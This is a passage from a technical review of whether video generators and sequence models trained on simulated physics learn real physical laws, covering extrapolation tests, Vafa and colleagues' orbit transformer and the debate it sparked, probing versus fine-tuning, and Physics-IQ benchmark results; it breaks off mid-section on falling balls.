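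More templates also bring the test scenes closer to the training scenes. Any set of four objects shares exactly three of them with 16 other sets. When 60 of the 70 templates are used for training, at least 7 of the 16 sets closest to a test template are in the training set, and about 14 are on average. The fall from 67 to 10 percent is therefore good evidence that the model can recombine familiar interactions, but not that it can predict a kind of interaction it has never seen.

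The judges also rated plausibility, which is less strict than a correct prediction. On new templates, the similarity to the simulator's video rose only from 25.5 to 27.3 dB, compared with 32.4 dB on familiar ones. Part of the difference comes from ambiguity in the picture. When a ball and an opening differ in size by less than a pixel, the picture doesn't show whether the ball will fit, and a model that predicts the wrong outcome can still produce a plausible video. In the implausible videos, objects vanished, rigid bars broke and mended again, or a ball passed through a bar.

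Two smaller experiments isolate how the models recombine events. In one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stood still, or the red ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The model correctly predicted both moving at once. In the other, half the videos showed two balls colliding and half showed a red ball bouncing off a wall. The model correctly predicted a blue ball bouncing off the wall after a collision. A program that replayed whole training videos could not have made either prediction. But when the bouncing videos did not include the red ball, the red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision, so the parts that the model recombined were still tied to particular objects.

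### Is extrapolation a fair test?

Kang and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the true law should predict correctly in any circumstances, as a person who knows the law can. One objection is that the training videos do not determine what happens beyond their range. For example, a rule that slows every ball faster than 4.2 to exactly 4.2 fits all the training videos. Physicists face the same problem, since Newton's mechanics describes everyday speeds extremely well but fails near the speed of light.

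The objection is weaker for these models than for a model trained on the cart with the braking driver. That model would have to predict the effect of a push that no recording contains. Here the three given frames show how fast the ball is moving, and the model only has to continue the motion. A prediction that a fast ball suddenly slows down contradicts those frames.

The evidence that the models imitate training examples is that their predictions err toward the speeds, shapes and sizes in similar training videos. Large errors outside the training range would not be enough evidence on their own, because a model could also fail by blurring the ball or making it stand still. Tests at the middle speeds missing from the training data are particularly informative because they require no extrapolation beyond the fastest or slowest ball.

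Missing information about the starting state does not seem to explain the failure either. In the collision scene, Kang and colleagues also gave a model the initial state as numbers or as a written description. Neither changed the error on familiar collisions. On unfamiliar ones, the numbers raised the error slightly and the text raised it a lot.

### Building the motion into the model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same failure when they retrained the smallest of these models for *Learning How the World Evolves*. They used the same simulator but added balls that bounce on the ground and balls that grow or shrink as if moving toward or away from the camera. They measured the error in position instead of velocity. For uniform motion, this error rose from 0.081 on familiar balls to 0.705 on unfamiliar ones.

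They then designed a model, LDR, with rules of motion in its structure. An encoder reduces each frame to a set of coordinates, which describe where its visual features are and how far they extend. Subtracting the coordinates of successive frames gives a velocity, and subtracting successive velocities gives an acceleration. At every later step, the model computes

new acceleration = acceleration + f

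new velocity = velocity + new acceleration

new position = position + new velocity

A small network supplies f, the change in acceleration, while the additions are fixed. To draw the new frame, the model warps the last given frame to fit the new coordinates. This carries over the ball's color and shape, much as Finn and colleagues' robot model moved old pixels instead of generating new ones.

The table compares the position errors of the two models, each trained on one task at a time.

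| Task | Diffusion, familiar | Diffusion, unfamiliar | LDR, familiar | LDR, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Falling | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Growing or shrinking | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| After a collision | 0.070 | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.104 |

The first three tasks are a weak test of Li and colleagues' claim that LDR is the first video world model to extrapolate learned dynamics, because they involve little dynamics to learn. A ball in uniform motion or free fall has constant acceleration, so the correct f is zero and the fixed additions are enough to predict its path. Collisions and bounces are a better test, because the acceleration changes abruptly and f has to supply the change. LDR was also much more accurate than the diffusion model on unfamiliar collisions, but its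 error was 65 percent higher than on familiar ones.

Li and colleagues also removed one part of the design at a time. Averaged over the tasks, LDR's position error was 0.013 higher on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. This gap grew to 0.168 when the network predicted the next change in the coordinates directly, without the chain of additions, and to 0.090 when the additions were kept but applied to an ordinary autoencoder's codes. The diffusion model's gap was 0.300. So the additions helped even without convenient coordinates, but the gap was smallest when the model had both.

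The size of LDR's advantage depended on the setup. When one model learned all five tasks, the diffusion model's difference was 28 times LDR's at 256 by 256 pixels but only 5 times at 128 by 128. Each result comes from a single training run. LDR also handles only simple scenes and may be unable to represent changes in appearance, such as a ball slowly changing color.

Zhang and colleagues also used Kang and colleagues' work as a test case for their theory of hidden variables, which depends on a preference for simple functions. They report that architectures based on this theory learned physical laws better than standard architectures did. This result, like LDR, suggests that a network's structure strongly affects how it extrapolates.

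### From small models to pretrained generators

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch so that they would know exactly which cases were new. With a model trained on internet video, a correct prediction might come from a similar clip in the training data. But training on small, uniform datasets may make shortcuts more likely. A large generator's training data probably includes squares and balls in many colors, moving at many speeds, so the rule "red objects are round" would fail on it. The results with more templates also suggest that variety helps.

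Kang and colleagues also took Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on internet video, and trained it further on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 on familiar balls and 0.908 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 90-million-parameter model. Pretraining did not solve the problem in this case. However, the pretrained model's error on familiar balls was also nearly four times as high, so it had adapted poorly to the simple scenes. The result is therefore a weak test of whether pretraining on varied video helps a model extrapolate.

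In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three pretrained video generators without training them further. In most tests, they gave a generator a simple drawn scene, such as a disk about to fall, and a prompt that described the physics, such as gravity on the Moon or Jupiter. A program then tracked the object and calculated the gravity, friction or bounciness that its motion implied. On simulated videos, the program's values closely matched the true ones.

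The gravity in CogVideoX's videos depended on the random seed, which fixes the noise a diffusion model starts from. With one seed, the model produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² for every request between 5 and 15. With another, it produced about 7.1. Neither of the two explanations tested fits this result. If the model imitated the nearest familiar case, a request for unusually strong gravity should produce the strongest gravity that is common in its training videos. If it fell back on a single default, such as Earth's gravity, every request should be pulled toward the same value, whatever the seed.

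The evidence is limited because ten of the 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity produced no clip with motion regular enough to measure. The other eight produced enough clips to compare the explanations. Both explanations failed in all eight, but the seed clearly accounted for the values in only five. Khanbayov and Kurban also note that two of the generators have newer versions.

These results do not directly contradict the finding that Kang and colleagues' models imitate nearby training examples. Those models received three frames that showed the ball's speed, while the pretrained generators got most of their information about gravity from words. A generator that ignores the words has no requested value to match, but it could still produce a familiar kind of fall with each seed. Khanbayov and Kurban also had to guess which values are common in the generators' training data.

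In an additional test closer to the earlier experiments, they gave the generator DynamiCrafter the first and middle frames of a fall, so that the gravity could be inferred from the frames. The program could measure about 90 percent of the resulting clips, and in all of those the implied gravity was close to zero. That is far below the range of 5 to 15 that they had assumed to be common, so copying the nearest common value does not explain the result.

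A generator may encode a ball's motion even when it continues the video incorrectly. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) could read the initial velocity of Kang and colleagues' falling balls from the internal states of three pretrained generators.

Other groups have tried to improve large generators' motion with further training or a different kind of output. *PhysRVG* (2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards based on physics. It shows examples in which the generator continues collisions involving several objects and pendulums more complicated than those in its training data. The model in *What Happens Next?* (2025) predicts the paths of points instead of pixels, so it does not have to generate colors or textures. On the Physics101 dataset, its squared error was a tenth of the video generator Wan's in many examples. After training only on synthetic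 scenes, it also produced plausible motion for unfamiliar real objects, but the set of real scenes was too small for a reliable measurement.

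## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law?

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His rule predicts their positions very well but contains no forces. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, in which two bodies attract each other with the force

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's law of gravitation, and concluded that theirs did not. In February 2026, two other groups replied, one attributing the failure to the network's design and the other to the test.

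### What orbits reveal about gravity

Like the recordings of the braking driver, a recording of an orbit may fit more than one law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In suitable units, both cause an acceleration of 1 at distance 1. An object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows exactly the same circle under both laws, so even an endless, perfect recording of that orbit cannot show which law applies. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish the laws, because its acceleration there is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.14.

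Orbits of different sizes also remove this ambiguity. Under the spring-like force, every orbit takes the same time, while under gravity an orbit four times as wide takes eight times as long. Vafa and colleagues' training data included planets at many distances from the same star, so it could rule out the spring-like force.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

The team simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU) from the star. One AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and the planets did not affect each other. Each system produced a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced one week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the rest.

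The network was a 109-million-parameter transformer, the design behind large language models, and it likewise predicted the next token in a sequence. The team divided each axis into 7,000 bins and used one token per bin, so a position took two tokens. The training set held 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in position. Judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report, copying the last position would reach about 0.998, so the comparison with copying is more informative. The transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of copying for one step and about 1,000 times smaller for a rollout of 100 steps, so it had clearly learned how planets move.

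### The inductive bias probe

A few examples of a new task usually fit many rules. The tendency of a learning method to prefer some of these rules over others is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer rules based on the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative position and relative velocity. They tested this in five steps:

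1. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. Every example paired an orbit with a number computed from its state by a linear formula, and the formula differed between datasets.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continued training all its weights on the new task.
3. They gave all 100 copies the same new orbits and measured how much the outputs for any two orbits differed, averaged over the copies.
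4. They repeated this with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state instead of the past positions.
5. They grouped the pairs of orbits by how similar the oracle's outputs were, and checked whether the network's outputs were similar for the same pairs.

If two recordings of the cart on its track end in the same state, any function of the state has the same value for both. A fine-tuned copy that gives them different values must be using something else, such as where the cart started. The probe does not score accuracy, because a model can correctly generalize from 100 examples in several ways.

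When plotted against the oracle's results, the network's results were far from the 45-degree line expected if the two generalized alike. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states and different outputs for orbits with nearly the same state.

One possible objection is that the oracle received information the network could not infer. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, since a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to accelerate. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both visibly moved, and gave it two labeled points from every orbit on which they later tested it. The results were still poor.

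### Five formulas for gravity

They also fine-tuned the original network to output the force itself. In one experiment, the network received the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets and predicted the rest poorly. Missing information about mass cannot explain this failure, because the team had scaled the forces on each planet to a maximum of 1, which removes the masses.

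In a larger experiment, the network learned the strength of the force from 9,000 simulated systems, plus two labeled points from each of 1,000 test systems. The team then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions:

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
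| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. When the team replaced the network with a simple method that averaged the two training examples with the most similar true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than for the more basic finding that the network's outputs did not follow Newton's law. All five samples, each of 1,000 randomly chosen points, came from one fine-tuned network. If the network's outputs follow no short formula, a search program will fit their irregularities differently each time, even if the network always does the same thing.

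### Othello: enough of the board to list the legal moves

The team used the board game Othello to find out what such networks learn instead of the full state. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. The networks learned to predict the next move from lists of moves in 20 million games, without ever seeing a board. In all five network designs, the top prediction was legal at least 99 percent of the time.

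For Othello, the inductive bias probe assigns each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 examples. One score then measures whether the network gives the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and a second measures whether it treats different boards differently. On both, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with the same design but no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network better at grouping sequences by board, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart.

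Most of the confusion was between boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's second score was 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and the other four designs showed the same pattern. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits the training task, because a network can list the legal next moves without telling apart boards that share them.

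The networks had still learned much that was useful about the board. After further training to decide which color had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one trained from random weights. Pretraining also helped all the other designs on this task. In a simpler test, where a token moves along a line of two to five positions, the networks' inductive bias was good for the shortest lines and got worse as the lines grew. The low Othello scores are therefore evidence that the networks' representation of the board was incomplete rather than absent.

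### Did the position tokens cause the failure?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit network missed Newton's law and look for the cause in its design. The network represents each of the 7,000 bins on an axis as a token with a code of 768 numbers. These numbers are random at the start of training, so the codes for neighboring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

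To test how well the trained network released by Vafa's team had mapped tokens to positions, Liu and colleagues tried to read each token's coordinate from its code with a linear formula. The R² was about 0.86 on both axes. If all bins count equally, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity.

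The poor map may explain less than the paper suggests. It shows only what a linear formula can extract from the codes at the network's input. The network predicted the next position very precisely, so its later layers must have had much better information about where the planets were.

The bins may also have made the force hard to detect because of their width. At Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, gravity bends a planet's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 AU in a week, roughly the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). At Jupiter's distance, the deflection is 27 times smaller, far too small to show up in three successive positions. To predict such a planet's position accurately, the network has to combine many earlier positions, which favors fitting the shape of the whole orbit over calculating the force from the latest points.

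Liu and colleagues studied the map on a simpler task, predicting a point that swings back and forth. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data shrank as the training set approached 100 million tokens, and longer codes did not help. The map was much better with 128 bins, but such wide bins limit how precisely the network can represent a position.

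### Continuous coordinates and noisy training

Liu and colleagues' first remedy is to drop the tokens and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with squared error as the loss. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to rollouts, in which small single-step errors grew so quickly that predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Tokens limit this growth because every prediction has to land in one of a fixed set of bins.

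The second remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training while leaving the target exact, which prepares the network for the slightly wrong inputs it gets during a rollout. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated orbits with half-widths of 0.5 to 2 units, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. Too much noise hid the orbit. With well-chosen noise, networks with continuous coordinates were more accurate than the best networks with tokens, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, networks with tokens could be more accurate when there was a lot of data, which probably explains what Vafa's team had seen.

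### A short window for forces, a long one for ellipses

Even with both changes, the network did not represent the force precisely. The third remedy is to limit how far back it can look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t+1) = 2r(t) − r(t−1) − GM·Δt²·r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the deflection by gravity. The two latest positions are all the formula needs, so Liu and colleagues compared a network that could see two positions with one that could see 100. They used linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from the internal activations. One was the force. The other was the geometry of the ellipse, meaning its length, its width and the direction in which it points.

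| Quantity read from the network | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² of 0.999 | R² of about 0.9 |
| Geometry of the ellipse | R² of about 0.9 | R² of 0.998 |

They call the short-window network Newtonian and the long-window one Keplerian. Intermediate windows gave intermediate results. The long-window network also made more accurate rollouts, which they explain by saying that a whole-orbit fit is more robust to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents the force less precisely.

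The difference between the columns is better evidence than the value of 0.999. GM was always 1 in these simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which both networks received as input. An accurate readout of such an easily calculated quantity is weak evidence on its own. But the force was equally easy to calculate for both networks, so this cannot explain why the readout was much more accurate with the short window.

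A two-position window probably would not have worked on Vafa and colleagues' data either. Their stars had different masses, and two positions are not enough to determine how strongly a star pulls. Half of their sequences had six months between positions, and a planet 0.3 AU from a star like the Sun completes about three orbits in that time. The formula above does not work over such a long step, so a network would have to take many small steps internally, while an ellipse gives the later position directly.

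Whether ellipse fitting counts as a shortcut depends on what the network is for. In a simulated world where planets do not affect each other, every orbit is an ellipse, so ellipse fitting never fails. It would fail if a heavy planet passed near the orbiting one or a rocket pushed it. After a sudden push, the two newest positions would show the new velocity, but most of the 100 positions in a long window would still lie on the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the force to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. Pushing a planet mid-orbit would be a simple test of this.

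### Does fine-tuning erase the force?

The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* describes Newton's law as "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions. But Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that an ordinary transformer does encode the force approximately, and that fine-tuning, which Vafa's team used to look for the force, destroys that encoding.

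They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. After training it to predict positions, they froze its weights and trained a linear probe to predict the force at the next time step from the activations in one of its later layers. The same probe had to work at every point of every orbit. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range and compared it with other methods.

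| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Internò and colleagues then looked at what fine-tuning had changed. The early layers stayed almost the same, while the weights in the later layers changed by about 10 percent and the activations there no longer resembled the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the correlation with the planet's speed and distance fell by about 0.15, but the correlation with mass did not fall. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data. Every example had a star of exactly one solar mass, although the original training had covered many masses, and the forces also varied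 less. A network can reduce its error on such data with rules that do not hold elsewhere.

This explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' experiment with the Sun's planets, where the star's mass never varied, but not their larger experiment, where the 9,000 systems had stars of many masses and the formulas were still nonsense. The two results compared in the table also seem to differ in both the training data and whether the model was frozen. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 orbits for training the linear probe but describe the fine-tuning dataset as small and narrow, so some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may come from the data rather than from freezing the model.

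The evidence that the frozen network contains the inverse-square law is weaker than the correlation suggests. Internò and colleagues list three formulas that symbolic regression produced from the probe's output. The best contains 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which they treat as noise. Another, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. The probe's correlation was above 0.85 for most of the Sun's planets but only about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus, the probe followed changes in the force well but got its size wrong by about 70 percent. Fine-tuning did far worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter.

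A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of 0.83. Liu and colleagues could read the force with an R² of about 0.9 from the network that they classify as fitting ellipses. The datasets differ, and Internò and colleagues' test was harder because it used unfamiliar orbits. Even so, a readout this accurate is compatible with a network that mainly fits ellipses.

Their own theory points the same way. It assumes that the network predicts a change and adds it to the present state, and it sets a limit on the probe's error:

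probe error ≤ C₁·ε + C₂·K²·Var(x) + a small term for the time step

C₁ and C₂ are constants, ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the variance of the state, and K measures how far the physical quantity is from a linear function of the state. For a nearly linear quantity, K is close to zero, and a probe can read the quantity from any accurate predictor, whatever method the predictor uses. A successful probe then shows little beyond the predictor's known accuracy. Gravity changes steeply near the star, so the limit is looser and a probe is less certain to succeed.

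### Energy in simulated fluids and stars

Internò and colleagues applied the same frozen probe to networks that predict the next state of a fluid. They used simulations of a turbulent layer of cooling gas, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The probe had to estimate the gas's total internal energy (its heat energy) under conditions missing from the training data. It applied one linear formula to the activations at every grid point and summed the results.

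For the turbulent gas, the best network gave a correlation of 0.83, and symbolic regression reduced the probe to 1.48·P, where P is the pressure. The correct formula is 1.5·P. The network could produce this result without rediscovering the law, because pressure was one of its inputs and only had to be preserved in a readable form. A linear probe on the raw input did much worse, with a correlation of 0.32, but it had a separate weight for each of about 65,000 input values, so it could easily overfit. A fairer baseline would have used a single formula for all grid points, as the main probe did.

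For the supergiant, the correlation was 0.91 and the formula was 1.45·P + 0.42·ρv², where ρ is the density and v is the speed toward or away from the star's center. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of moving gas and point out that it has the right units. But internal energy does not include the energy of bulk motion. The term may appear only because hot gas and fast-moving gas tend to occur together in this star.

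The supernova is the paper's best argument against fine-tuning as a test. All four networks predicted it badly, and even for the best network, a probe on the frozen network estimated the energy with an average error of 140 percent. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18 percent and raised the correlation to 0.71. The network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning, but someone who looked only at the fine-tuned result would conclude that the original network had already understood the explosion.

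A simple control for this danger is to fine-tune an untrained network on the same examples, which shows what a network can learn from those examples alone. Vafa and colleagues did this for Othello. The fluid results also suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always destroy physical knowledge. For the turbulent gas, fine-tuning the whole network gave a correlation of 0.81, almost the same as the frozen probe's 0.83.

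Accurate prediction did not guarantee a good readout either. On the supergiant, a Fourier neural operator had a prediction error of 0.05 and a probe error of 95 percent. An older U-Net predicted less accurately, with an error of 0.09, but its probe error was only 26 percent. The linear probe's error therefore depends partly on how each design stores information, so a failed readout does not prove that the information is missing.

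### Readable, used, or helpful for new learning

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, describe a network that encodes a quantity without using it. They trained it to predict a pendulum's next state and could read the pendulum's energy from its activations with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the energy with the corresponding part from a different state, and let the network predict one step. If it used the energy, its prediction should have changed in line with the new value, but the correlation was −0.01. When they trained an added output on the same activations to predict the highest point of the swing, which depends on the energy, the correlation was 0.97.

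Liao and Cao found the same in a simulated orbit under gravity. The energy was readable with an R² of 0.80, but replacing it had no consistent effect on the next predicted state (a correlation of −0.02). A network can predict that state from position and velocity without calculating energy. The test can miss some uses of a quantity, since a network may store it in several places and they changed only one. But the test did predict which models would do well, whereas two models in which the correct quantity was perfectly readable differed 7.2-fold in accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

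Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that predicts closing brackets. The number of brackets still open could be read from its activations, but removing this information did not reduce its accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Esmati and colleagues note that in video generators, too, the layers that are easiest to read need not be those that most affect the output. By contrast, *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that activations related to energy contributed more to a model's forecasts of motion when those forecasts succeeded, though the study estimated these contributions mathematically, without changing the activations.

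None of this shows that Internò and colleagues' network ignores the force. Calculating an orbit step by step requires the force but not the energy. But they only read the force from the network and did not alter it. A direct test of whether the network uses the force would replace the encoded force with a stronger one and check whether the next predicted position moves closer to the star by the right amount. Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network needs the same test, because they also relied on linear probes.

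Vafa's group appears not to have published an answer to either paper, but its 2025 paper gives reasons for distrusting readouts. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a probe cannot show which one the network relies on. The result can also depend on how the researcher describes the state. In earlier work on Othello, probes gave different results when researchers labeled the discs by color than when they labeled them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

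The group also has a different main interest, which is whether what a network has learned helps it with new tasks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one of the researchers says that a model useful for science "would need to adapt". The orbit network fails this standard even though the force was readable before fine-tuning, because a scientist who fine-tuned it on a few known forces would still get wrong forces everywhere else.

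Users can also adapt a network without fine-tuning all its weights. In Internò and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe on frozen activations gave usable forces on unfamiliar orbits. So the same network can look helpful or useless for a new task depending on how the user adapts it. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, researchers could repeat Vafa and colleagues' test on the same 100 small datasets, freezing the network and training only a linear readout. If the outputs then followed the oracle's, the fine-tuning would be mostly at fault. If they did not, the network's representation would be a poor basis for learning from few examples, even though a probe trained on thousands of orbits can extract the force from it.

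## Large video generators tested on real physical scenes

Companies rarely publish which videos they used to train their generators, so outsiders cannot be sure that a test case is unfamiliar, as Kang and colleagues could with simulated balls. Researchers instead film an event themselves, give the generator the opening and compare its continuation with what happened. The generator cannot have been trained on the new footage, but it may have been trained on videos of similar events. Unusual scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, reduce this risk.

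### Physics-IQ

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a widely used test of this kind. The team filmed 66 scenes involving solid objects, liquids, heat, light or magnets. They staged each scene twice under identical conditions and recorded each take with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A generator receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds if it accepts a single image, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. In the domino scene, this frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Most of the generators also receive a written description of the scene.

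A program marks the pixels that change noticeably between frames and compares the marked areas in the real and generated clips. The overlap is the number of pixels marked in both clips divided by the number marked in either. One score uses all places where anything moved during the clip, a second compares the clips frame by frame, and a third weights each place by how much movement occurred there. The fourth score is the mean squared error between the pixels of the real and generated clips.

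Suppose a real ball rolls across a table, and the generated ball follows the same line at half the speed. The generated ball covers only half the line in the same time, so the spatial overlap is about 0.5. But the frame-by-frame overlap soon drops to zero because the slower ball falls behind.

Even two real takes do not match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues used the match between them as a ceiling, which counts as 100 on the combined score. They tested eight versions of six generators:

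| Generator | Input | Overlap in place | Overlap in place and time | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real take | – | 0.678 | 0.535 | 100 |
| VideoPoet | Video | 0.204 | 0.164 | 29.5 |
| Lumiere | Video | 0.170 | 0.155 | 23.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | Image | 0.201 | 0.115 | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet | Image | 0.141 | 0.126 | 20.3 |
| Lumiere | Image | 0.113 | 0.173 | 19.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Image | 0.132 | 0.076 | 14.8 |
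| Pika 1.0 | Image | 0.140 | 0.041 | 13.0 |
| Sora | Image | 0.138 | 0.047 | 10.0 |

The generators often predicted timing less accurately than location. Pika reached 21 percent of the ceiling for predicting where things happened, but only 8 percent for predicting where and when they happened. VideoPoet and Lumiere scored higher when given video as input, which shows how fast things are moving.

To measure realism, the team showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that accepts video and text, a real and a generated clip of each scene and asked which was generated. It was right 86.9 percent of the time for Lumiere with video input but only 55.6 percent for Sora, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. By this measure, Sora's clips were the most realistic, but Sora had the lowest physics score. Across the eight versions, realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated (r = −0.46,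 p = 0.25). The results are good evidence that realistic video can be physically wrong, but eight versions are too few to show that the two qualities are unrelated. Sora also lost points for cutting to other camera views, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physical error.

In a clip generated by Runway Gen 3, someone lowered a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appeared, which the match then lit. Each frame looked realistic, but the sequence was impossible.

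### Clearer prompts and newer scores

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 clips used as test cases. They found that 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physical effect, such as a rotating apparatus. They rewrote the prompts, removed the unrelated movement from the reference clips and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. The table shows average scores before and after all three changes.

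| Generator | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Much of Sora 2's low original score had little to do with physics. On the verified test, the new prompts alone raised its score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement. Wan 2.2's score fell the most when the team removed the unrelated movement, so part of its original lead came from matching motion that the test was not meant to measure.

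Clearer prompts can also reveal more of the outcome. In one scene, the original prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe toward a rubber duck. The new one states that the ball "hits the rubber duck", although Rädsch and colleagues wanted prompts to specify the cause of an event without describing its effects. Moving the duck out of the ball's path while keeping the prompt the same would show whether the generator follows the picture or the prompt.

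The verified score for a clip is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1. Three are the clip's overlap scores, each divided by the second real take's score. The fourth is the second take's pixel error divided by the clip's. In a scene with constant movement, a frozen copy of the first image gets zero on the three overlap numbers. But if its pixel error is twice the second take's, it still scores 12.5 out of 100, about half of P-Video's average. It would therefore be useful to add this persistence baseline to the table.

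Scores for hosted generators can also go out of date even when the product's name stays the same. In October 2025, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run of the original test. With the same prompts, it scored 13.5 in December and averaged 12.7 in April 2026.

The 2025 results no longer represent the best systems. According to Rädsch and colleagues, the highest score on the original test had reached 62.6 by mid-2026, with a method that guides a generator using a separate latent world model. On the verified test, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 for its own generator, the highest of 17 in a comparison based on scores from September 16, 2026. Most clips earn partial credit, so this score is not the percentage of scenes the generator got right.

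### Falling balls

A score for a whole scene does not show which physical rule a generator got wrong. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, isolated gravity. They rendered pictures of sports balls 0.5 to 4 meters above the ground, had generators continue them and measured the time t until the ball landed. For a ball that starts at rest at height h, this time implies a gravity of

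g = 2h/t²

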